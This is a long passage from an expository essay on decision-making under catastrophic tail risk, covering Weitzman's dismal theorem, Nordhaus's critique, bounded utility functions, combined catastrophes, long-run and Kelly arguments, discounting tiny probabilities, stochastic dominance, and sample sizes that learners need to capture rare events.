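Data from ordinary events may not be enough to determine which kind of tail a hazard has. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fits a Pareto curve, with an exponent close to 3, and a bell curve to the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both curves have a median of 3°C and a 15 per cent probability of at least 4.5°C. But the probability of at least 10°C is 1.4 per cent under the Pareto curve and 7 in 10 million, or 20,000 times lower, under the bell curve.

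Even this difference has little effect if the losses grow slowly. Weitzman applies a damage formula from Nordhaus's climate model to 10°C of warming, though Nordhaus never meant it for such high temperatures, and finds that the warming would cost 19 per cent of world output. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year for two centuries, that loss would leave output at 44 times today's level instead of 55 times. He concludes that a fat tail for temperature makes extreme warming important only if damages at high temperatures are much worse than the formula implies. For someone who is risk-neutral about output, warming of 10°C or more could add at most 1.4 per cent of output to the expected loss, even if it destroyed all output.

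### When the expected loss is infinite

When the exponent α is 1, losses between 10 and 100 million contribute as much to the average as losses between 1 and 10 million, and every later tenfold band contributes the same amount. There is no last band, so the average is infinite. When α is below 1, each band contributes more than the one before.

The St. Petersburg game is the classic example. It usually pays out winnings, but it works equally well with losses. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the loss is 2ⁿ. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of the game adds exactly 1 to the expected loss:

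½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Suppose a town faces this game next year. It could do nothing, halve every loss, or make the game a million times less likely to take place. The expected loss is infinite in each case, because half of infinity and a millionth of infinity are still infinite. λ, the amount by which the last unit of effort lowers the expected loss, is therefore undefined.

The town can still rank some plans without using the average. Halving every loss is better than doing nothing because the loss is smaller however the coin falls. But one plan might halve the loss only when n is odd, and another only when n is even. Comparing them toss by toss gives a difference of ½ − ½ + ½ − …, which does not converge to any value.

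According to *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, options with infinite expected utility contradict the axioms of expected utility theory, so the theory has to exclude such distributions or bound utility. Either change makes the town's expected loss finite. The expected loss is 30 if the town ignores games longer than 30 tosses, and 31 if it counts every loss above 2³⁰, about a billion, as 2³⁰. Capping losses still counts preventing the longest games as a benefit, while ignoring those games treats them as impossible. If a billion is everything the town owns, it can't lose more than the cap anyway.

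The exponent determines how much the choice of bound matters. In the St. Petersburg game, raising the bound a thousandfold adds only 10 to the expected loss. The wildfire records had an exponent of about ½, which would make the average fire size infinite if forests were unlimited in size. With that exponent, raising the bound a thousandfold makes the expected loss about 32 times larger, so the expected loss depends largely on the bound chosen.

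### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman derives an infinite expectation from a distribution that looks harmless. A society consumes 1 today and C in about two centuries, net of all climate damage. It has the standard utility function from the previous section, with risk aversion η, so an extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−η). Weitzman asks how much consumption the society would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. Leaving impatience aside, this amount is the average of C^(−η).

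Suppose first that the logarithm of C follows a bell curve and that the society knows the curve's centre and its spread, s. The price is then finite. For example, it is 1.65 when η = 2, the centre is zero and s = 0.5.

Now suppose the society has to infer s from n past observations and a vague prior belief. Bayes' rule then gives it an average of many bell curves, some narrow and some wide. Far from the centre, almost all the probability comes from the wide ones, so the averaged curve, a Student-t distribution, falls only as a power of the distance from the centre. Over the same distance, C^(−η) grows exponentially, which eventually more than offsets any power-law decline, so the price is infinite for every finite n.

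Weitzman makes the price finite again by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some floor D. He derives the floor from V, the rate at which the society would trade consumption against the risk of its own destruction. When η = 2, D = 1/(1 + V). Studies of how people value their own lives suggest a V of roughly 100, which puts the floor at about 1 per cent of today's consumption. V should be much higher for a whole civilisation, but nobody knows how high. Under the dismal theorem, the price grows without limit as V does, for any given amount of data.

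Continuing the example with η = 2 and a spread of 0.5 shows when this matters. The "degrees of freedom" of a Student-t distribution rise with the amount of evidence about s:

| Lowest possible consumption | Price if s is known | Price with 10 degrees of freedom | Price with 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of today's | 1.65 | 2.1 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 1.65 | 2.2 | 540 |
| 0.01% | 1.65 | 2.7 | 21,000 |

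The theorem holds in the last two columns. However, with ten degrees of freedom, someone could be wrong about the floor by a factor of 100 and still get roughly the right price, whereas with three, the floor determines nearly all of the price.

A society that believes in a bell curve ends up with a heavy tail because it is uncertain about s. An optimiser that knows the distribution has no such uncertainty, so the column where s is known applies to it. But the price can still be infinite, because that requires only a heavy tail and a value of extra consumption that has no upper limit. Both conditions could hold if, for example, the logarithm of consumption were known to follow a Student-t distribution, and the price would then be infinite. Knowing the distribution therefore protects against the dismal theorem only if the true tail is thin enough.

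### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's reply

Nordhaus uses a simpler model with a known heavy tail to show that a heavy tail alone is not enough to make the expected loss infinite. Suppose the probability that consumption falls below a small fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c^α. If η is above 1, the loss of utility has a Pareto tail with exponent α/(η − 1), so a higher η makes the tail heavier. The expected loss is finite if η is below α + 1, and Weitzman's price is finite if η is below α.

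To estimate α, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1 per cent of cases. His estimate of α was 4.2 for all falls of at least 15 per cent, and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent, though with a wide margin of error. He concluded that if α were 3, the price would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he considered higher than people's normal risk aversion.

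That threshold is too high by one. In Nordhaus's formula, the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^α, but for a Pareto tail with exponent α it is proportional to c^(α−1). With an exponent of 3, the price is already infinite at η = 3, and with his estimate of the exponent for the worst collapses, it becomes infinite at about η = 2.4. Economists often use values of η between 2 and 5, so his data are less reassuring than he suggests. The data also describe single countries, which could trade with the rest of the world and get help from it.

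Nordhaus's second objection is to the utility function. If utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could wipe out all consumption, even if the probability of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). He finds this unrealistic and would treat zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

Nordhaus also thinks physical evidence can limit the tail. In ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica, temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together. This is partly because warming raises carbon dioxide, so the correlation overstates how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet. Nordhaus therefore uses it as an upper bound and suggests ruling out more than about 12°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already argued that such a bound would not settle the matter, because nobody can reliably limit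 the damage that extreme warming would do.

Nordhaus's most important objection for a decision-maker is that the dismal theorem does not include policy choices. It concerns the price of a guaranteed unit of consumption, but someone choosing a policy needs to know what each option changes. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their impacts would be equally bad under every plan and would not affect the comparison, however much they added to the expected loss.

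Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this critique, Nordhaus's *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (March 2009). His main reply was that removing the infinity is easy but leaves the problem in place, because any bound on utility, damages or probabilities gives a finite number that can be enormous and depend on details nobody can justify. He added that Nordhaus used the same utility function in all his own models, so its odd behaviour near zero was a problem for them too.

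They also disagreed about whether the world could wait and change course if warming turned out to be severe. Weitzman pointed to how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. By his rough figures, 35 per cent of what people emit remains after a century and 20 per cent after a thousand years.

Weitzman's last argument is that a policymaker who thinks the fat-tailed and thin-tailed models are equally likely should lean towards the fat-tailed one, just as a homeowner would buy fire insurance if one of two equally credible experts advised it. This is sound reasoning about expected loss when both models give finite expected losses. If the fat-tailed model gave an infinite one, even a one-in-a-billion chance that it was right would be enough to determine policy, so the argument depends on finding a credible bound.

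### Utility functions that keep expectations finite

Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013) argue in *Economics meets statistics* that the dismal theorem results from combining a utility function with an incompatible distribution. They prove that expected utility is finite for every distribution only if utility is bounded.

Weitzman's price is finite under a different condition. Let A(x) be absolute risk aversion, the percentage rate at which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption x rises. Under standard assumptions about risk aversion, the price is finite for every distribution exactly when the integral of A(x) from zero up to some positive level is finite. This means that an extra unit of consumption must have a finite value even to someone who has nothing.

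The standard function fails this test because A(x) = η/x, whose integral down to zero is infinite. Exponential utility, 1 − exp(−bx), passes because A(x) is constant. Its drawback is that relative risk aversion, the quantity called η above, keeps rising as people get richer. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto utility*, propose a compromise:

U(x) = 1 − (h/(x + h))^k

This utility function behaves much like the standard one at ordinary levels of consumption, but it stays finite at zero, and its relative risk aversion never exceeds k + 1.

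Ikefuji and colleagues replaced a bell curve for economic shocks with a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom in a two-period model of the economy and climate. This made it about 43,000 times more likely that half the world's population would end up in extreme poverty, though the probability was still only about 2 in 100,000. The best policy under either distribution was to cut emissions by 9.1 per cent in the first decade.

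They count this stability as a strength, and for ordinary shocks it is. But it also follows from the value their function assigns to the worst outcome. With their settings, a chance of about 1 in 840 of losing all consumption for a decade counts the same as losing 1 per cent of it for certain. Anyone who considers total loss much worse than that needs a different function, and may get a different policy. The conditions guarantee that an optimiser has finite numbers to compare, but not that those numbers are right.

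### Several catastrophes at once

Large catastrophes cause another difficulty even when every expectation is finite. In the earlier examples, each town official could handle one hazard separately by comparing the benefit of effort with its price, λ. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this approach can fail when the catastrophes, or the measures against them, take a large share of total consumption.

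In one model, several types of catastrophe occur at known average rates, and each catastrophe permanently reduces consumption by some percentage. For each type, w is the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to eliminate it, and τ is the share it would have to give up. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society should avert every type for which w exceeds τ.

One example has three catastrophes and η = 2. Society would pay up to 50 per cent of consumption to avert the first, and averting it would cost 33.3 per cent. Society would pay up to 37.5 per cent to avert either of the others, and averting each would cost 20 per cent. Averting any one of the three passes the ordinary cost-benefit test because society would pay more than it costs.

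To compare combinations, Martin and Pindyck convert each share into utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The first catastrophe has B = 1 and K = 0.5, while the others each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. The best combination is the one with the highest score, found by adding the benefits and multiplying the costs:

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption left after paying | Score |
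|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 |
| First only | 67% | 1.33 |
| First and second | 53% | 1.39 |
| All three | 43% | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 64% | 1.41 |

If society could avert only one of the three catastrophes, it should choose the first. But the best plan is to avert the other two and leave the first. Once society has averted those two, averting the first as well would raise the numerator by 45 per cent, from 2.2 to 3.2, but the denominator by 50 per cent. A planner who started with the most valuable project and then added others would miss the best combination.

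The same thing happens with many small catastrophes. Suppose society would give up 2 per cent of consumption to avert each one, and that averting each one costs 1.5 per cent. With η = 2, it should avert only about 17 of them, however many there are. With η = 4, it should stop at about six, because each further payment hurts more as people become poorer. When η is above 1, the catastrophes that society does not avert also raise the amount worth paying to avert any other, because they make the future poorer.

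Under logarithmic utility (η = 1), these effects cancel and the ordinary test works. Martin and Pindyck also require each catastrophe's damage to have a tail exponent above η − 1, the condition for a finite expected loss in Nordhaus's model.

The choice becomes simpler if society can pay to reduce a catastrophe's probability without eliminating it. Suppose that equal cuts in the probability each take the same percentage of remaining consumption, so removing the first half takes the same percentage as removing the second. Each catastrophe then has a fixed ratio of benefit to cost, B/ln(1 + K), and society should compare all the ratios with a single threshold. This threshold serves the same purpose as λ, but it rises as society averts more. In the example, the ratios for the second and third catastrophes exceed the threshold, so society should avert both completely. It should also reduce the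 probability of the first by about 27 per cent, which raises the score slightly, to 1.42.

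## What averages over many repetitions show

Many people care about averages because they predict what happens over many repetitions. If independent trials all have the same finite expected loss, the weak law of large numbers says that, with enough trials, the average loss per trial is almost certain to be as close as anyone likes to that expected loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the resulting argument by the mathematician William Feller, which concludes that whoever always chooses the option with the lowest expected loss will almost certainly do best in the long run.

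The encyclopedia also lists objections. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, one trial can affect the next, and an outcome that is "almost certain" is still not certain. Rare catastrophes also raise the question of how long the long run is.

### How long the run has to be

An event with a probability of one in a million per trial has a 90 per cent chance of happening at least once in 2.3 million trials. In n trials, an event with probability p happens np times on average, and the count typically differs from that average by about √(np). This typical difference falls to 10 per cent of the average after 100 million trials, when the average count is 100. If each trial lasts a day, 2.3 million trials take 6,300 years and 100 million take 274,000.

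Suppose a precaution costs 5 per trial and prevents a one-in-a-million loss of 10 million. Skipping it has an expected loss of 10 per trial, so the precaution is worth buying. Yet over 1,000 trials, an agent who skips it has a 99.9 per cent chance of finishing 5,000 ahead and a 0.1 per cent chance of finishing about 10 million behind.

| Trials | Chance that skipping has cost less so far | Average extra loss from skipping |
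|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 500,000 |
| 1 million | 37% | 5 million |
| 10 million | 3% | 50 million |
| 100 million | About 1 in 80 million | 500 million |

The cautious agent is more likely than not to be ahead only after about 693,000 trials, or 1,900 years of daily trials.

The trials can be spread across places instead of time. A million towns that each face the hazard once and share the losses get the same average loss as one town that faces it a million times. The hazards can also differ, as long as they are independent and none is too large compared with the rest. The average loss of an insurer or a national government is therefore likely to be much closer to the expected loss than a single town's is. Nobody can share the loss in this way if the catastrophe would strike everyone at once.

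### Judging by results

Suppose a firm has 1,000 managers who buy the precaution and 1,000 who skip it, and reviews them after 1,000 trials each. On average, one of the careless managers has suffered the catastrophe. The other 999 have better records than every cautious manager, so if the firm promotes the best half, almost everyone it promotes will be careless. Yet the careless group has an expected loss of 10 million, against 5 million for the cautious group. The firm may miss this even if it pools the records, because there is a 37 per cent chance that no careless manager has had a catastrophe.

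The same thing happens wherever people or processes keep whatever has worked best so far, unless the records are long compared with 1/p. This is a reason to distrust track records as evidence about rare losses, but it does not count against minimising expected loss when the distribution is known, because the optimiser can calculate in advance that skipping preparation loses more on average.

The long-run argument has a weakness, however. As Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, it relies on the principle that people should follow whichever policy is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best. Under that principle, people should skip the precaution if they face 1,000 trials but buy it if they face 10 million, even though 10 million trials are just 10,000 runs of 1,000.

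The economist Paul Samuelson showed in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that a rule of choosing whatever will more probably leave you better off can even rank options in a circle. Suppose X has a 51 per cent chance of a small gain and a 49 per cent chance of a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z has a 51 per cent chance of a small loss and a 49 per cent chance of a large gain. The rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z, each by 51 to 49. But if X and Z are independent, X turns out better than Z only if X brings its small gain and Z its small loss, which happens 26 per cent of the time. The rule therefore also ranks Z above X.

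### Samuelson's objection to the long run

Samuelson offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. With 100 bets, he would have had a more than 99.9 per cent chance of coming out ahead.

Samuelson replied that this ignores how bad the unlikely losses would be, up to $10,000. He proved that if someone would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the sequence could lead to, the sequence can't have a favourable expected utility for them. The proof works backwards from the last bet. The person would rather not take it, whatever happened before, so 100 bets are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

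Suppose the colleague counts every dollar below his starting wealth as 2.5 dollars. One toss then offers him an equal chance of gaining 200 or losing the equivalent of 250, so he refuses. Two tosses have an expected value of ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = 25, so he accepts. Samuelson's theorem does not apply because its condition about wealth fails: after winning the first toss, he would take the second. Samuelson warned in a footnote against stretching the theorem to such cases. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) shows that accepting a long series of good bets is both consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) continues the dispute by considering people who become less averse to a given risk as they get richer.

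A risk-neutral optimiser makes the same choice however many times the trial is repeated. The precaution costs 5 and saves 10 on average in one trial, and costs 5 million and saves 10 million on average in a million trials. Repetition only makes it more likely that the actual savings will exceed the cost.

Samuelson also corrected a common explanation of insurance. An insurer that covers twice as many ships doubles the most it can lose, but the risk to each owner falls because more owners share the losses. His colleague should therefore have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. Anyone with a smooth utility function will accept a favourable bet if it is small enough.

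### A justification that needs no repetition

The main alternative to the long-run argument starts from rules for consistent preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. Completeness means the person can compare any two gambles, and transitivity rules out circular preferences like Samuelson's. Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so bad that no probability of it is small enough to accept, much like the axiom behind Chichilnisky's lemma. Independence means that a preference between two gambles does not reverse when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions.

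Independence makes the probabilities multiply. Suppose an agent is indifferent between losing 1,000 for certain and taking a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe. Suppose also that the agent will face this choice only if an event with a probability of 1 per cent happens, and will otherwise lose nothing. By independence, the agent should also be indifferent between a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of the catastrophe. If the agent would pay 10 to remove the first risk, then by transitivity it should also pay 10 to remove the second. This equals one in a million multiplied by a loss of 10 million, even though the catastrophe may happen only once or never.

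This argument supports expected utility, not expected money. The L of 10 million comes from the agent's choices between gambles, and a different agent could have a different L. The axioms can also be disputed, and proposals to ignore small probabilities violate the independence axiom.

### Losses that end the sequence

The long-run argument relies on the trials continuing whatever happens, but a bankrupt firm can't make up its losses next year. The simplest remedy is to include lost future earnings in L. Suppose a factory worth 1 million earns 1,000 a day, and each day there is a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion that would destroy it and end the business. A precaution costs 5 a day. If L includes only the building, the expected loss is 1 a day, too little to justify the precaution. But at a discount rate of 0.01 per cent a day (about 3.7 per cent a year), the future earnings are worth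 10 million. Including them raises the expected loss to 11 a day, which justifies the precaution.

Ruin is harder to handle when people can choose how much of their wealth to risk each time. Suppose a gambler has a 60 per cent chance of winning an even-money bet. Each dollar staked gains 20 cents on average, so a gambler who maximises expected money stakes everything in every round. After ten rounds, the gambler's average wealth is 6.2 times the original amount, but there is a 99.4 per cent chance that the gambler has nothing.

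The Kelly criterion, published by John Kelly in 1956, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth instead. Here it means staking 20 per cent of current wealth each time. After ten rounds, the Kelly gambler has on average only 1.48 times the original wealth, but the median outcome is a gain of 22 per cent. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) explains that, in the long run, a Kelly gambler will with probability one be richer than anyone using a different strategy. However, the criterion can require extremely large bets, which Ziemba lists among its drawbacks in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016). If the chance of winning the even-money bet were 99 per cent, the Kelly stake would be 98 per cent of the gambler's wealth.

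Maximising the expectation looks reckless here, although it favoured caution in the example with the precaution. In both cases, much of the expectation comes from an unlikely outcome, which is ten wins in a row here and a catastrophe in the earlier example.

### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters uses examples like Kelly's to criticise expected values more broadly. In Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, a coin toss either increases a player's wealth by 50 per cent or reduces it by 40 per cent. Expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $1 have about $130 on average, but the median player has half a cent, and 86 per cent have lost money.

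Peters and Gell-Mann object that an expected value averages over many parallel copies of the player, while a real player has one life and cannot use the other copies' winnings. As they write, "If we lose our house, we cannot bet the house again." They propose maximising the growth of wealth over time. If gains and losses add up from round to round, this means maximising the expected change in wealth, which is the same as minimising expected loss. If each round multiplies wealth by some factor, it means maximising the expected change in the logarithm of wealth, as Kelly did.

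For a rare catastrophe, minimising expected loss and maximising growth differ when the loss is a large part of the agent's wealth. To prevent the one-in-a-million loss of 10 million, someone minimising expected loss would pay up to 10 per trial. Someone maximising growth would pay almost the same, 10.05, with wealth of 1 billion. With 20 million, the figure rises to 13.9, and with 10.1 million to about 47. With exactly 10 million, the catastrophe would leave nothing, so someone maximising growth would give up any amount short of everything to prevent it, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example.

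Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory never relied on averages over time or parallel worlds. It applies to a single choice by a single person, and the expected value doesn't have to be an amount anyone receives. They also give an example in which the growth rule goes badly wrong. Someone starts with $10,000 and faces three rounds of either process A or process B. Under A, every round divides wealth by 1,000. Under B, each round has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dividing wealth by 10 to the power of 200,000, and otherwise multiplies it by 10. B has a 99.97 per cent chance of ending with $10 million, while A always leaves a small fraction of a cent. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because the rare disaster in B is so extreme on a logarithmic scale.

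Over enough rounds, process B would almost certainly end up worse, as the growth rule predicts. But the example lasts only three rounds, so the rule has the same problem here as the long-run argument for expected loss. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that their methods give little insight into gambles that really happen only once, though they consider such gambles atypical.

The two sides are closer mathematically than their argument makes them seem. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) shows that a growth rate can be written as the expected rate of change of a function of wealth, and *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* describes growth maximisation as expected utility maximisation with a known utility function. The two sides disagree about whether that function comes from how wealth grows or from what people want.

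Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the growth rule with expected utility theory for an investor choosing between shares and a safe asset. If shares return 5 percentage points more on average and have a volatility of 20 per cent, an investor following the growth rule would borrow to hold 125 per cent of their wealth in shares. Expected utility theory gives the same answer for logarithmic utility, but an investor who is five times as risk-averse would hold only 25 per cent. More harshly, Toda argues that Peters's approach makes few testable predictions, and he doubts that it can model even an investor who earns, spends and saves over three periods.

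The growth argument is most useful for showing why it is a mistake to simply add up money when losses reduce what someone can earn later. Once L includes that damage, the agent can minimise expected loss as usual. For someone whose welfare depends on the logarithm of wealth, this gives Kelly's answer.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers would rather ignore the smallest probabilities than adjust the losses. In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, to avoid paying huge sums to play the St. Petersburg game. Monton defended this view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that maximising expected utility can give people a high probability of ending up poor for the sake of prizes they will almost certainly never win.

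Someone has to choose the threshold, and proposals vary widely. Kosonen reports that the naturalist Buffon set it at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because Buffon thought reasonable people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks the threshold can reasonably differ from person to person.

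The choice can greatly affect how high a dike is built. In South Holland, the best dike has a 1 in 125,000 chance of failing each year. Applying Buffon's threshold to each year separately would mean ignoring floods above 5.00 m. The country would then build the dike to exactly that height, which became law in 1958, and bear the extra total cost of 115 million guilders. Condorcet's threshold would leave the best height unchanged. So would Buffon's if the engineers applied it to a whole century, because the chance of failure over 100 years is about 1 in 1,250.

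This dependence on the period is one case of a more general problem, which is that many ignored risks can add up to a large one. In the example with the precaution, someone who ignores a one-in-a-million risk in every trial has a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in a million trials. Kosonen gives two examples with many people. If someone fires into the air above a crowd in celebration, the risk to each person may be negligible even though the bullet will probably hit somebody. In the other, an asteroid is approaching and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are a million systems, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance. If all the operators try, they will almost certainly succeed, but if each ignores the small chance, nobody tries. The operators could instead consider their joint chance of success, but then what each should do would depend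 on how many others there are.

The simplest version of the rule also fails when outcomes vary continuously. The probability that the sea will peak at any exact height, such as 6.2 m, is zero, so the rule would ignore every flood. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version called "tail discounting". The optimiser ranks the outcomes from best to worst and ignores those at either end whose combined probability is below the threshold, except to break ties.

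Tail discounting can still lead to inconsistent choices over time. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000, and a town owns a defence against a loss of 10 million. The loss has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in stormy years, which are 1 per cent of all years. Before the town knows whether the year will be stormy, the probability of the loss is 1 in a million, so the town ignores it and would sell the defence for a cent. If the year turns out to be stormy, the probability rises above the threshold, and the town would pay up to 1,000 to buy the defence back. Kosonen regards problems of this kind as perhaps the most serious for all versions of the view.

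Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, a later defence of the rule, argues that people's evidence is usually too coarse to support definite probabilities for very unlikely outcomes, and that rounding them down to zero is then sometimes justified. This reason does not apply to an optimiser that knows the distribution.

### The devil's deals

Counting small probabilities also has strange results, which makes the arguments against ignoring them less persuasive. Beckstead and Thomas show this with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers ten years instead, with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer, and dies that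 night.

Every trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Timid theories imply that some of the trades are not improvements, and reckless theories imply that the last ticket is better than the first. The only other option is to deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

The same series works for losses, starting from a guaranteed loss of 1. Each step multiplies the loss by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1 per cent, so the expected loss becomes 9.99 times larger. If losses have no upper limit, an optimiser will accept a larger guaranteed loss to avoid the last gamble, with its minute probability, than to avoid any of the earlier ones. If losses cannot exceed 100 million, the expected loss rises for eight steps and then falls by 0.1 per cent at each further step. After about 18,400 steps, it is below 1, and the optimiser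 would rather take the gamble than lose 1 for certain. Under Buffon's threshold, an astronomically large loss has its full weight at step 9,205 and none at step 9,206.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid theories have trouble even without extremely small probabilities. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. In 99 per cent of the cases where the first raffle would have saved 1,000 people, a second version saves 10,000, and in the other 1 per cent it saves 999. The second version is surely better than the first, and a third, which raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, is surely better again. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an unimaginably large number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If each change is an improvement, the last raffle is better than the first. Yet for some numbers, a timid theory implies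 that it is not, because under such a theory no increase in the number saved can make up for the drop from 10 to 9.9 per cent.

Reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff above any guaranteed finite payoff. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that they would in practice force people to keep acting on tiny differences in the probability of infinite value, since nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible. A known distribution raises this problem only if it includes infinite payoffs or losses.

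### Choosing without expected values

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, looks for a middle way based on the almost universally accepted principle that a rational agent should never choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if its chance of exceeding each level of loss is no higher than the other's, and is lower for at least one level.

This principle alone rarely settles a choice. In the precaution example, neither option dominates, because buying the precaution brings a certain loss of 5, while skipping it brings a small chance of losing 10 million. Tarsney points out that one option can come to dominate when the agent is uncertain about other losses, because the principle applies to the total loss, including losses the agent cannot influence.

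Buying the precaution raises the total loss above a given level x if the other losses are between x − 5 and x. Skipping it does so if the other losses are between x − 10 million and x and the catastrophe happens. Buying therefore dominates if, for every x, the other losses are at most a millionth as likely to fall in the first range as in the second. The second range is two million times as wide, so this is true if the other losses are spread out evenly enough.

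Suppose the probability density of the other losses falls exponentially on both sides of its peak. The precaution dominates if the density falls by 63 per cent over a distance of at least 6.3 million. If the other losses follow a bell curve, the precaution does not dominate however widely they are spread, because the density falls too steeply far from the centre.

Suppose the catastrophe has a probability of one in a trillion and a loss of 10 trillion. The expected loss is still 10 and the precaution still costs 5, but the required distance rises to 6.3 trillion. With the same background uncertainty as before, the agent may either buy the precaution or skip it. In this way, Tarsney's approach agrees with expected value in most cases without requiring people to act on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme outcomes. It sets no fixed threshold for which probabilities are small enough,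 and Kosonen notes that with enough background uncertainty of the right kind, stochastic dominance sometimes requires reckless choices too.

Tarsney thinks such uncertainty is unavoidable for anyone who cares about the total value in the world. A town that counts only its own losses may have much less uncertainty, and the principle may then not determine whether the town should buy the precaution.

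Whether an agent must take a precaution can therefore depend on uncertainty about distant events that the precaution does not affect. Beckstead and Thomas object to a similar dependence in timid theories. However, Kosonen draws on Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) to show that stochastic dominance conflicts with the principle that unaffected distant events should never matter, so anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must let them matter in some cases. The conflict arises when local and distant outcomes are correlated, and it also affects reckless theories.

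## What proofs of convergence guarantee when the optimiser learns from samples

An optimiser can learn from samples if it doesn't know the probabilities, or if it knows them but the expected loss is too large a sum to calculate. Proofs about such learners typically guarantee that, with enough samples, the excess loss will probably fall below some small number ε. Excess loss is the expected loss of the learned policy minus that of the best available policy. Because it is an average over all events, it can be small even when the policy fails completely in a rare event.

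Suppose the learner's policy matches the best policy except in one event of probability p. Its excess expected loss is then p times its excess loss within that event. If the guarantee limits excess expected loss to ε, it limits the excess loss within the event to ε/p. When ε is 0.0001 and p is one in a million, that limit is 100. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee therefore places no restriction on how badly the policy performs in the event. The policy could fail completely every time the event happened and still have an excess expected loss of at most one in a million, a hundredth of what the guarantee allows.

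A smaller ε would help, but it takes more samples. Suppose a learner tries 1,000 policies on the same n samples and picks the one with the lowest average loss. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of a sample strays from the true average, shows that

n = 2(M/ε)² ln(2K/δ)

samples are enough, where K is the number of policies, M is the largest possible loss and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With M = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, that is 2.1 billion samples. If one of the policies never loses anything, the learner can pick any policy with a perfect record, and (M/ε) ln(K/δ) samples are enough, or about 99,000.

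### Giving the catastrophe its true size

Capping every loss at 1 treats a catastrophe as no worse than the worst everyday failure. If complete failure in the rare event really has a loss of a million, the learner should use that figure. The event then has a weight of 1, and an excess loss of ε = 0.0001 allows at most an extra 0.01 per cent chance of failing when the event happens, whereas under the cap the same ε allowed certain failure.

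| | Losses up to 1 | Losses up to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of failing in the rare event that ε = 0.0001 allows | 100% | 0.01% |
| Samples that are enough in general | 2.1 billion | 2.1 × 10²¹ |
| Samples that are enough if some policy never loses anything | 99,000 | 99 billion |

The objective is now right, but the learner needs far more samples. As with the town's simulated years, 100,000 draws miss a one-in-a-million event about 90 per cent of the time, and the data are then the same whether the loss from the event is 1 or a million. In the other 10 per cent of cases, the event gets at least ten times its correct weight. The estimate of its contribution to expected loss is therefore badly wrong in every sample of this size, even though it is correct on average across samples.

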